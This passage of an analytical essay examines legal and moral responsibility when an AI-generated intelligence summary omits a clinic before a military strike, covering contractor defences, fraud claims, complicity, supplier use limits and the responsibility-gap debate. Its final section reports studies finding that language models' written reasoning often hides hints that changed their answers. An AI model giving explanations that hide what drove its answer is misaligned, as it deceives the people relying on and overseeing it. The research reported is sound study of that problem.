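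Heller (2025) defends the comparison in his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that an autonomous weapon is acceptable in a given situation only if it can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state that wants to use it has to show this. If its unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than people's predictable ones, he sees no moral argument against it. This is a strong answer to those who would ban such weapons whatever their record, but a weaker answer to Bo's point about accountability, because a system can kill fewer people and still leave nobody answerable for those it kills.

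Heller is right about a single decision. If a tired analyst, rather than a model, had overlooked the clinic, the colonel's criminal liability would be the same. Across a campaign, though, the gap can grow even by his own test. Suppose a model halves the share of strikes that go wrong but lets a headquarters carry out five times as many. The number of wrong strikes then rises to two and a half times what it was, and most of them will be mistakes that criminal law excuses. Some human omissions are also deliberate, and a court can punish the person responsible, but there is no such person when a model leaves something out without anyone intending it.

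No court seems to have tested any of this. Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting, and neither Coco nor Scharf and Bazzy, writing in 2026, mention such a case.

### What the state still owes

If no individual is guilty, the state may still be responsible for what its armed forces did, even if they exceeded their orders. The First Additional Protocol and the Hague Convention of 1907 both make a state liable to pay compensation if it breaks their rules. A claimant generally does not have to prove that any officer had a guilty mind.

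A claim against the state suits the compound strike much better than a criminal charge does. The captain, the colonel and whoever set the deadline all acted for the same state, so the claimant would not have to divide the blame between them. The state cannot blame the model either, because its own officers chose to rely on it. The claimant would still have to prove a breach. Many lawyers think an attack on a civilian building after an honest and reasonable mistake breaks no rule, so the claim would depend on showing that the staff could feasibly have checked further. The 40 unread reports would be the main evidence.

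A state that has broken the rules owes full reparation, which can include compensation, an acknowledgement of the breach and guarantees that it will not happen again. It must also investigate possible war crimes by its own forces. The families of the Minab victims could benefit from all of these before anyone identifies the officer who approved the strike.

Finding a court is difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have consented, and a state's courts normally grant other states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. Payment therefore tends to depend on diplomacy. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the United States agreed to pay 4.5 million dollars to the injured and the families of the dead, and later 28 million for the damage to the building. It described the payment to the victims as voluntary and did not accept legal liability.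 China had the diplomatic influence to press for that money, but the families of people killed in a small compound would not have that influence.

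## Judging the company that supplied the model

Families who cannot sue the state may turn to the companies that supplied its software. In the compound case, one company could have developed the language model and another built the platform that searched the intelligence collection, passed extracts to the model and displayed the finished page. Maven is arranged this way. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) in March, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models). If the line about the clinic never reached the model, the fault probably lies in the platform's search. If it did, the families would look first at the model's developer. They would need the decision record, which the government holds, to know which company to sue.

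### The government contractor defence

In an American injury case, the company would probably begin with the government contractor defence, which shields a supplier that built what the government specified. The Supreme Court created it in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a training crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards. The government's contract required an outward-opening hatch. No manufacturer could obey both that contract and a state-law duty to make the hatch open inwards, and the Court held that state law gives way to such a conflict if the supplier shows three things:

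1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court added the last condition because a supplier would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about risks.

The reasoning in Boyle comes from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for some injuries. One exception covers the government's discretionary choices, such as the design of a helicopter. Another covers the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in wartime. Lower courts later used the combat exception to protect companies, although the Act expressly excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency.

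### From the Vincennes to Bagram

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Relatives sued the government and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected both claims. It held that in wartime nobody owes reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, even if the military has mistaken them for an enemy. Allowing the suit against the manufacturers would have imposed that duty indirectly.

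*Saleh v. Titan* (2009) extended the protection for equipment to cover services. Former detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq said that contract interpreters and interrogators had abused them. The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to block their state-law claims because the contractors were "integrated into combatant activities" over which the military kept command authority. That test would almost always have protected a company whose engineers supported a targeting cell.

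The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the test in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. He had made the bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job. The explosion permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him. The Army's investigators blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's lax supervision, which also broke the base's rules.

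On 22 April 2026 the justices ruled six to three that federal law did not block Hencely's suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that, even if the military's interest in combat can displace state law, it does so only where the challenged action "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding Fluor liable.

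The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) concludes that the ruling also overturned the tests used by other appeals courts, including the Washington court that decided Saleh. It adds that Congress could restore the protection by statute, as it has done for contractors who test atomic weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected contractors to rethink their prices, so the Pentagon may pay for some of the new risk.

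Koohi is the closest precedent for the compound strike, but its legal status is now unclear. The families would say they are challenging the page, since nobody in the military ordered the company to produce an incomplete one. The company would reply that the strike killed their relatives and was the colonel's decision. It could add that Koohi does not depend on whether a contractor followed instructions, because in that court's view the people under attack were owed no care. Koohi presumably still binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, but not those in Florida, where Palantir is based.

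Justice Samuel Alito's dissent raises a problem that would be worse in a case about a language model. Fluor planned to blame the military for giving the bomber access to the base, so Alito expected jurors to judge commanders' decisions and lawyers to demand sensitive documents. The company in the compound case would certainly point to the unread reports and the colonel's four minutes. The government could then invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence on national security grounds, and without the captain's log the families might be unable to prove what the model wrote.

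### Does a general-purpose model fit the defence?

Boyle gave two examples of products that usually fall outside the defence. One was a stock helicopter ordered by model number, because the government has no particular interest in how its hatch opens. The other was an air conditioner for which the contract fixed the cooling capacity and left the construction to the manufacturer.

A commercial language model resembles both. The Pentagon buys much the same model as everyone else, and it asks for a result, such as a summary, without specifying how to produce it. No official decided that the model should sometimes leave out old reports. The defence therefore probably fails at its first condition. The Pentagon also wants new models in use within 30 days of release, which weakens the defence further because officials can hardly approve precise specifications in that time.

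The outcome could be different for a customised model, and some of the models on Pentagon networks are tuned for government use. If the military wrote a standing instruction to prefer recent reporting, and that instruction caused the omission, the defence fits well because the company did what the government told it to do. If the company wrote the instruction and an official signed off on it along with hundreds of other settings, a court would ask whether the official had considered it at all, since lower courts have generally refused to count a rubber stamp as approval.

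The company's best argument may be that the Pentagon knew what it was buying. Some lower courts have treated the government's decision to reorder a product with a known defect as approval of the defect, and everyone in the Pentagon must know that language models leave things out. But knowing that a product makes mistakes does not amount to choosing a particular mistake. If general awareness were enough, any company could claim the defence by printing "may contain errors" under every answer. Such a notice would also fail the third condition if the company's own tests had shown that the model dropped protected sites from 30 per cent of its summaries and the company had not disclosed the figure.

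Even without the defence, the company would have a good chance of winning. American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law, though a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI in 2025. The families would also have to show a defect, and a single omission by a program that works partly at random is weak evidence of one. Rerunning the model could help them. Suppose it left out the clinic in 15 of 50 runs, and a rival model on sale at the time left it out in two of 50. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, and the families could argue that a safer design existed.

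Causation is harder to establish because two officers stood between the page and the strike, and the company would say that either could have prevented it. How it had sold the product would then matter a great deal. A company that advertised its summaries as a way to avoid reading the reports could hardly claim that the captain's failure to read them was unforeseeable. The model's developer might also argue that it supplied only a component. The supplier of a sound component is not normally liable for defects in the finished system unless it helped assemble it.

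### Claims by the government

The government does not have to overcome any of these defences, but it must show that the supplier broke a promise in the contract. The government's standard terms for commercial products include a warranty that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. They also excuse the supplier from paying for the wider consequences of a defect once the government has accepted the product, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Under those terms, the Pentagon might recover part of what it paid for the summarising tool but not the compensation it paid to the families. Many AI agreements are prototype deals outside the standard terms, and the public has not seen most of their wording.

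A buyer who wanted a stronger claim could write a measurable promise into the contract. For example, the supplier might promise that, in tests on files of 40 reports, its summaries would omit a sign of a protected site no more than 2 per cent of the time. An omission rate of 30 per cent would then be a clear breach. The clause would probably not give the company the contractor defence against the families because, like the cooling capacity of the air conditioner, it specifies a result rather than a method.

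An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. A supplier may agree to cover the government's losses from claims over its product. Under a 1958 law, the government can also promise to cover a defence contractor against "unusually hazardous" risks. If the Pentagon had made that promise to the supplier in the compound case, a verdict for the families would cost taxpayers money and the company very little. It does not seem to be public whether any supplier of language models has such an indemnity.

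Fraud is a more serious accusation than breach of contract. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes the government three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the test is easier to meet than the one for most war crimes. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) reports that they filed a record 1,297 such suits last year, up from 980 in 2024. Bantz attributes part of the surge to people who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud, but this method is little use when the contract is classified.

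Knowledge may still be difficult to prove. *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) points out that a contractor could plausibly say it did not know about a model's false outputs, because the system produced them without any human decision. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about one bad summary but a poor one to a complaint about testing, because a company knows whether it ran a test. For example, in an older case described by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Justice Department alleged that a manufacturer had billed the Pentagon for "military grade" electrical relays while knowing that they did not meet the testing requirements for that label, and prosecutors did not need to show that any relay had failed in use.

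A current dispute concerns Rhombus Power, a California company whose platform forecasts events such as missile launches. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (November 2026) discusses an investigation published in October by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. According to POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, the company's chief executive said that it had forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day", and he told Ukraine's defence minister in a letter that the forecast was accurate to within 12 hours. Evidence from former employees, officials, emails and military assessments suggested that the product often performed worse than advertised. Staff at one or more commands thought that Rhombus was using its contacts among senior leaders to cover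 up failures. The company has won a contract worth up to 200 million dollars.

A former vice-president of Rhombus has also sued the company, alleging that it mishandled classified information to "falsely inflate" the abilities of products that were meant to draw only on open sources. Rhombus said that an outside law firm had found no evidence to support his allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

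Boasting at a conference would not by itself violate the False Claims Act. Anyone suing under the Act would have to connect a false statement to a payment and show that it mattered to the buyer. The Supreme Court has held that if the government keeps paying after it learns the truth, that is strong evidence that the statement did not matter. This would help any supplier whose software a command depends on every day. Claims about forecasts are easier to check than claims about summaries, because an investigator can ask for every dated forecast the system made. The wrong forecasts matter because a system that named a new date for the invasion every week for a year would almost certainly have come within a few days of the right one.

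Families gain nothing directly from a successful fraud case, because the money goes to the government and the whistleblower. But the case might reveal test results that families could use in their own suit.

### Complicity

The International Criminal Court can try only people, so a prosecutor there would have to charge an executive or an engineer. Some national courts can try companies. In January 2024, for example, France's highest court upheld a charge against the cement maker Lafarge of complicity in crimes against humanity over payments to armed groups in Syria.

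A company can be complicit in a war crime only if someone else committed one. If the captain was careless and the colonel honestly mistaken, there was no war crime for the company to assist, even if its model was defective. If there was a crime, the prosecutor must show that the company helped and had the required state of mind. The ICC requires that the company acted for the purpose of helping the crime, which a company selling software for profit can usually deny. A prosecutor would have a better chance in a court where knowledge is enough.

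The classic case concerned Zyklon B, a pesticide with ordinary uses such as fumigating ships and barracks. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the firm that had supplied it to Auschwitz. The court was satisfied that the owner and his deputy knew the SS was killing people with it, and both were hanged. The court acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the deliveries. An engineer who trains a model but has no say in its sale would be in a similar position.

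A supplier has to know of the crime it is charged with assisting. In 2007 a Dutch appeal court sentenced the trader Frans van Anraat to 17 years for supplying Saddam Hussein's Iraq with a chemical used to make mustard gas. It convicted him of complicity in war crimes but not in genocide, because prosecutors had not proved he knew of any intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. The law is less settled on whether general support for an army at war makes a supplier liable. The Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted General Momčilo Perišić in 2013 because he had not "specifically directed" his aid to the Bosnian Serb army towards its crimes, but the tribunal dropped that requirement the following year.

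A Contrario ICL argues that lawyers developed aiding and abetting before decisions were spread across designers, data and users, and that courts should now also consider people involved earlier, such as a model's developers. Courts could do this without changing the knowledge test, but they would seldom find developers guilty, because a developer may be unable to see what staff do with its model on a classified network. But if the developer learned that a targeting cell was using the model to remove clinics from summaries, and kept maintaining the service, its managers could be guilty in any court where knowledge is enough for aiding and abetting.

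The table applies all three kinds of claim to the compound strike.

| What the supplier did | Injury claim by the families | Claim by the government | Criminal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a stock model and disclosed its tested omission rate | Weak, because the officers had the warning | None, unless the contract promised a lower rate | None |
| Told the model to prefer recent reports, at the military's written request | Probably barred by Boyle | None | None |
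| Added the same instruction without telling anyone | Stronger, because the military did not order it | Possible breach of contract | None |
| Billed for tests on omissions that it never ran | Stronger, because it gave a false assurance | Fraud | Possible for fraud, but not for war crimes |
| Kept serving a cell that it knew was hiding clinics | Possible, though the officers' crime was the nearer cause | Depends on who in the government knew | Complicity, where knowledge is enough |

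### Palantir's answer and its critics

Palantir says publicly that its customers are responsible for their targeting decisions. Louis Mosley, who heads the company in Britain and Europe, told the BBC in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline that responsibility for how people use the output must always remain "with the military organisation". He called Maven a support tool and said that a human always makes the final decision. When the BBC asked about commanders who are short of time and tell their officers to approve the output without scrutiny, he replied, "That's really a question for our military customers." Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence work, told Janes in May 2026 that the system can be adapted to what a military requires. Janes understood from the company's representatives that parts of it can be automated so that a person approves a target and the software makes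 the connection to the weapon.

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London objected that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification", and that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software come to depend on it. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that AI tools can fail in subtle ways and that operators still trust them too much. Mosley answered that decisions are faster because of the efficiency Maven has made possible. The Pentagon, citing operational security, would not tell the BBC who would be held responsible if something went wrong.

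Mosley is right about who authorises a strike. Nobody at Palantir could have ordered the colonel to wait, and a supplier that decided how much an army must check would be doing a commander's job. His answer would also help a contractor in court, because after Hencely contractors are safest when they can describe the conduct being challenged as the military's own decision.

It does not cover the design of the product. The company decides whether a summary appears with its sources beside it, whether the screen lists reports that the summary does not cite, and whether an officer can press "approve" before opening any of them. The captain and the colonel used those features as supplied. The Vincennes inquiry recommended changes to the Aegis displays even though it blamed the crew's mistakes and not the equipment. The military can ask for a different screen, but it first has to know that the present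 one misleads people. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, question whether the Pentagon has enough access to proprietary systems to monitor their performance. A supplier that withholds the test data can't fairly say that the customer accepted the risk.

### Anthropic's limits on use

Anthropic tried to keep some control over what the military did with its model. Its terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and in late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hours later Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies from hostile countries. According to AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026), defence contractors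 then had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their work for the department. A false certification could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had exceeded its legal powers. On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the designation. The Pentagon had also relied on a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear a challenge under that law. By September that court had not suspended the designation. Vincent reported that Emil Michael told a defence industry conference that month that he expected the court to rule within a month or two. By October the Pentagon had replaced Claude. The litigation is about how far the government may punish a supplier, and neither court was asked to decide who is responsible for a strike.

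But the two sides took opposite views of what a supplier should control. Kyrylenko (2026), in the conservative magazine The New American, cites Michael's account that Anthropic offered exceptions for particular uses during the negotiations. Michael objected that he couldn't "predict for the next 20 years" what the military might need. His objection matters for responsibility because if a company can refuse a use in the middle of a campaign and soldiers die as a result, its executives have taken part in a military decision for which no voter or superior officer can hold them to account.

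But the developer usually knows more than the buyer about what its model does badly. A manufacturer that knows its product is unsafe for some purpose ought to say so, and refusing to sell it for that purpose is a natural next step. A Contrario ICL raises a different concern, that private limits are becoming rules of war which a company can rewrite when it likes. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in 2024 and later, after public criticism, clarified that its models should not directly facilitate lethal targeting. By September 2026 ChatGPT was running in Maven, a targeting platform, so either OpenAI had changed the limit again or it was interpreting "directly" narrowly.

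A supplier that limits how its model may be used takes on more responsibility in some respects. The limit is evidence that the supplier foresaw the danger. In American law, someone who undertakes to protect others and does it carelessly can be liable to the people who relied on that protection. A company that promised to watch for forbidden uses and then stopped would therefore be in a worse legal position than one that had promised nothing. Monitoring can also give the company the knowledge that a charge of complicity requires.

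Those rules reward a company for asking no questions less than they seem to. A company that sells for "all lawful purposes" has also made a choice, and it still has to disclose the dangers it knows about if it wants the contractor defence. A company that sets limits should carry less of the blame when somebody breaks them, provided that it made them clear and did not quietly tolerate the breach. The limits should not reduce its blame for the uses it allowed.

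Anthropic's terms would have permitted the captain's request, as would a contract with no limits. Condensing 40 reports is not mass surveillance of Americans, and a colonel made the final decision, so no autonomous weapon was involved. The same questions about testing and warnings would apply to any company that had supplied the model.

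## Moral responsibility for advice that cannot be inspected

Even if no court convicts the colonel and no supplier pays, the families of the people killed at the compound can still ask whether anyone deserves blame. Philosophers usually blame a person for a harm only if that person had control over what happened and knew about it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a responsible agent as someone who knows the facts surrounding an action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

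The colonel had control, because the colonel could have refused the strike, ordered new imagery or waited. People who approve attacks do not always have that much control. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the Oxford philosopher Simpson imagines an operator who holds down a button while a ship's defences engage 1,000 targets in five seconds. She approves every shot, but five milliseconds per target is too little time to judge any of them. If a superior allowed the colonel only four minutes to decide, the colonel has a weaker version of the same excuse.

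Opaque advice mainly threatens a commander's knowledge of what they are doing. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people can know what they are doing under one description and not under another. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour knows that she is turning on a light but does not know that she is killing anyone. Likewise, the colonel knew that the strike would hit a compound but not that it would hit a clinic.

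The condition also covers what a person was in a position to know, so it matters which part of the advice was hidden. Nobody could have worked out from the model's calculations why it left out the clinic, but anyone with the right clearance could have opened the six-year-old report. People can check a summary against its sources even if they don't understand how the program wrote it. The model's opacity matters much more for a forecast or a battle plan, because there is no source to check it against.

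### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias was writing about machines that learn. One of his examples only gives advice: a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and asked whom a court should try. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

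1. It is wrong to use a means of war if, typically, nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. People can justly be held responsible only if they had enough control and knowledge.
3. The makers of a learning machine cannot control or predict what it does in use.
4. The commander who sends it into action cannot do so either.
5. The machine itself cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
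6. Therefore nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up learning machines and would have to find another way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow expected that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but he saw a version of it wherever people rely crucially on an AI's judgment. He gave the example of a pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe.

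Sparrow argues that respect for the people killed in war requires someone to be responsible for their deaths. If nobody is, he says, we treat them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Baum and colleagues add that people who expect blame take more care. But Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidental deaths in war, and he objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. One failure at one compound for which nobody was to blame would therefore not make it wrong to use language models for summaries.

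The premise about makers is weaker for language models than for the machines Matthias had in mind. His strongest examples keep learning after they leave the factory, whereas a model used in a headquarters usually stays the same until someone installs a new version. Its maker cannot predict which page will omit a clinic but can measure how often this happens. Matthias dismisses such figures because a statistical fact "is not a guarantee against errors". That is true, but blame does not require a guarantee. We blame a drunk driver for a crash even though he could not predict which corner he would miss.

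The premise about the commander is the weakest. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells land off target. Sparrow rejects the comparison with autonomous weapons because they choose their own targets. A model that condenses reports leaves that choice to the colonel, so the comparison holds. Matthias would reply that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check everything it produced. This objection has some force, because the captain used the model to avoid two hours of reading. But a second analyst looking only for civilians and protected sites might have needed 30 minutes.

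*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes the premise that a machine cannot deserve blame. Even if the model could deserve blame, the colonel would not automatically deserve less, because two parties can both be at fault.

When a machine only advises, then, a gap opens only if everyone who relied on it was blamelessly ignorant.

### Ignorance that is itself a fault

Ignorance is culpable if it results from an earlier failure for which the person was responsible. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the blame for the harm back to that failure. In this case, the colonel failed to ask whether anyone had read the 40 reports, although lives depended on the answer.

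*Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), a post about companies on the American Philosophical Association's blog, rejects the excuse "We didn't know what the model was doing". It uses the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, of things we know we don't know, and opaque ignorance, of things we cannot yet imagine. An officer who has learned that summaries leave things out is consciously ignorant of what a particular summary omits and can do something about it. The colonel did not have to imagine a clinic to ask "Are there civilians here?", which is an ordinary question before any strike.

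How much this proves depends on when ignorance is culpable, which philosophers have long disputed. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that it is culpable only if it results from something the person did or failed to do, knowing it was wrong. On their view, a colonel who never thought to ask a required question may not be to blame, unlike one who knowingly skipped it. Most people judge more harshly and blame a father who forgets his child in a hot car, although he never decided to take a risk. This everyday standard is also broader than legal recklessness, which requires awareness of the danger. It seems the better standard for officers, who accept a duty to think about such questions when they take the job.

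Baum and colleagues doubt that blame can be traced further back to the people who built or bought a system. So many people contribute that it may be impossible to identify anyone at fault, and even a well-tested system can fail in a situation nobody foresaw. The system may also have been the best available. Suppose the model missed protected sites in 2 per cent of files and tired analysts missed them in 5 per cent. The officer who introduced the model would have reduced the danger, and it would be odd to blame her for the sites it still missed. She would still be at fault if she had dropped a check that could have caught some of them.

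### Trusting an expert whose reasoning is hidden

Commanders also rely on people whose thinking they cannot inspect, and no headquarters could function if this made their trust irresponsible. A colonel who asks a meteorologist about tomorrow's fog does not follow the calculation, and nobody blames the colonel if a competent forecast is wrong. Matthias himself notes that we cannot look into other people's heads, and he describes examinations and psychological tests as ways around this.

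Moral responsibility depends on whether the commander had good grounds for trusting the advice, and there are usually more of these for a person than for a language model. A meteorologist has qualifications and a record on the same kind of question. She will probably mention a storm even if the commander asked only about fog, and she can lose her job for careless work. Testing a language model on similar files could give it a record, but not the other grounds for trust. If the same model serves 20 headquarters, it may also make the same mistake in all of them, which 20 meteorologists are less likely to do.

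If the colonel thought the captain had written the page, the colonel was trusting a trained officer, which is much easier to defend. The captain would then deserve more of the blame, for letting the page pass as a person's work.

Baum and colleagues think that unexplained advice puts a decision-maker in a dilemma. In their example, a manager named Herbert uses a program to shortlist job applicants. If the program's output matches his own judgment, it adds nothing. If it differs, he cannot tell whether it reflects something he missed or a mistake by the program, so whatever he does is arbitrary and he is not directly responsible for the result.

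This underrates both agreement and track records. Suppose that a colonel is right about 80 per cent of buildings and a model about 90 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that "military" and "civilian" are equally likely beforehand. If the two agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.97.$$

When the colonel and the model disagree, the model is right about 69 per cent of the time ($0.18 / 0.26$), so the colonel has a reason to lean towards the model, and a better reason to order another check before attacking. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can help, but say that it is often hard to establish or no better than the human's. They are right about many staff tasks, such as summarising, because nobody records how often the summaries are good.

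In the compound case, the colonel had read only the model's page and had no separate opinion, so the colonel's apparent agreement with the page gave almost no evidence that the advice was right.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a president or general agree in advance to accept blame for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding office. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to a ship's captain answering for the crew. Consenting beforehand is supposed to make the arrangement fair, even if nothing else connects that person to the harm. The same person would also receive the praise when things went well. If nobody will accept these terms, they argue, nobody should use the weapons.

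The general who approved the model for targeting work, well above the colonel, would be the natural person to sign for its advice. Having to sign would give that general a strong reason to ask for test results first. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept such terms, and if many would refuse, it would be useful to know that before a war.

Agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If an innocent woman volunteers to serve her brother's prison sentence, her brother is still the one who committed the crime. Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal, in which a general agrees to take the blame, resembles scapegoating, but they argue that consent removes the unfairness. Consent can make it fair to dismiss the general or demand an apology, which is role responsibility, but it doesn't show that the general did anything wrong. It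 is also doubtful that officers can consent freely when refusing may end their careers, though Champagne and Tonkens would hold whoever applied the pressure responsible instead.

### The commander as a supervisor

The legal doctrine of command responsibility doesn't cover a model's mistakes, but command responsibility can also be understood more broadly as a moral idea, in which commanders deserve blame if they could supervise a subordinate, knew or should have known of a danger, and failed to act. Oimann and Salatino (2025), of the Belgian Royal Military Academy, ask whether this idea works when the subordinate is an autonomous weapon. They find it plausible in theory but have serious concerns about how it would work in practice.

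Giving orders may weaken the feeling of having done something. In a 2018 experiment by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the commander told the agent to give the victim painful shocks. The researchers asked people to estimate the time between an action and its result, because people tend to judge the gap as shorter when they feel that the action is their own. By this measure, both those who gave orders and those who obeyed them had a weaker sense of agency than people acting for themselves. In a later study, brain areas linked to empathy were less active in people who chose which order to give than in people who chose and acted themselves.

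Oimann and Salatino do not excuse commanders for feeling distant from the result. People can be responsible without feeling responsible, and armies hold commanders responsible partly to make them supervise properly. In practice, an officer who feels distant from the result may check less. Oimann and Salatino also warn that calling a machine a subordinate encourages superiors to blame it, and perhaps to use it more because they can blame it.

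Oimann and Salatino are also concerned about what happens to the subordinate's share of the blame. A captain who carelessly left the clinic out of a handwritten page would deserve blame for the omission, but a model that leaves it out deserves none. The colonel is responsible for relying on the model, but Oimann and Salatino think that responsibility for the harmful outcome cannot pass completely from a machine to a commander. They call the part left over "residual responsibility".

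They also report an answer from Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who see no reason why the total blame should match what a human subordinate would have deserved. This seems right about a single case. If everyone took proper care, it is no more puzzling that nobody is to blame than it is after a lightning strike. The answer is more troubling when applied to an institution, because an army could reduce the blame its members deserve by replacing careless people with software that makes the same mistakes. However, whoever chose to make that replacement can be judged for that choice.

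Supervisory responsibility fits advice better if the captain is the subordinate. The colonel could train, question and correct the captain, so not finding out whether the captain had checked the page is an ordinary failure of supervision.

### Advice that no human would have found

Simpson's chapter describes the hardest case for blaming commanders. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played it once in 10,000 times, but the move was decisive. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military systems to produce it too, for example by recommending a tank where doctrine calls for soldiers on foot.

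A commander cannot check a system's surprising advice against her professional judgment, because the advice's value lies in contradicting that judgment. She can only consider how reliable the system is in general, and Simpson holds that the people who tested and authorised it are mainly responsible for establishing that. In his view, if she follows the guidance on its use and the plan fails, she is not to blame. Most of the responsibility moves to the institutions that approved the system, and if its expected benefits justified its risks, possibly nobody is to blame. Simpson extends this to unsurprising advice and concludes that she would deserve no praise for a victory. If a system is known to achieve objectives with less risk to troops and civilians, he thinks commanders have a duty to follow its advice.

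His argument is persuasive about a commander who gambles on a strange plan after the system has tested well. But a system can be reliable overall and still perform poorly when its advice is surprising. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are conventional and 50 are surprising. If 930 of the conventional ones and 20 of the surprising ones are good, the system is right 95 per cent of the time overall but only 40 per cent of the time on the surprising ones. Brilliant and terrible moves can look the same beforehand, so the authorities would need to record the system's performance on surprising advice separately.

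Simpson also gives reasons to doubt that anyone could compile that record. Training cannot reproduce a real enemy who adapts, and nobody can find out how a rejected plan would have gone. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played itself 4.9 million times under fixed rules with a clear winner, and war offers nothing similar. If the authorities cannot establish that the system is reliable, their approval alone cannot absolve the commander. Filler objects more generally that ethical conduct in war cannot be reduced to technical compliance.

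A commander may be unable to judge why a plan would win but still able to find out whether a building it targets is a clinic, just as the spectators who could not understand AlphaGo's move could see at once that it was legal. She can be to blame for not checking the target even if she is blameless for trusting the strategy. The captain's page was not a case of unpredictable brilliance, because it was a summary, and nobody wants a summary to surprise the reader by leaving things out.

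### When the model gives its reasons

AlphaGo gave no reasons for its moves, but a language model can write a page of argument for one. Baum and colleagues recommend that systems explain their advice by giving reasons, as a human adviser would, so that the decision-maker can weigh them. To meet their standard, the model's argument must include only information that actually contributed to the advice, so an invented justification would not qualify.

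Language models do not reliably meet that requirement. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A", but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be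 longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are poor evidence that an explanation is honest.

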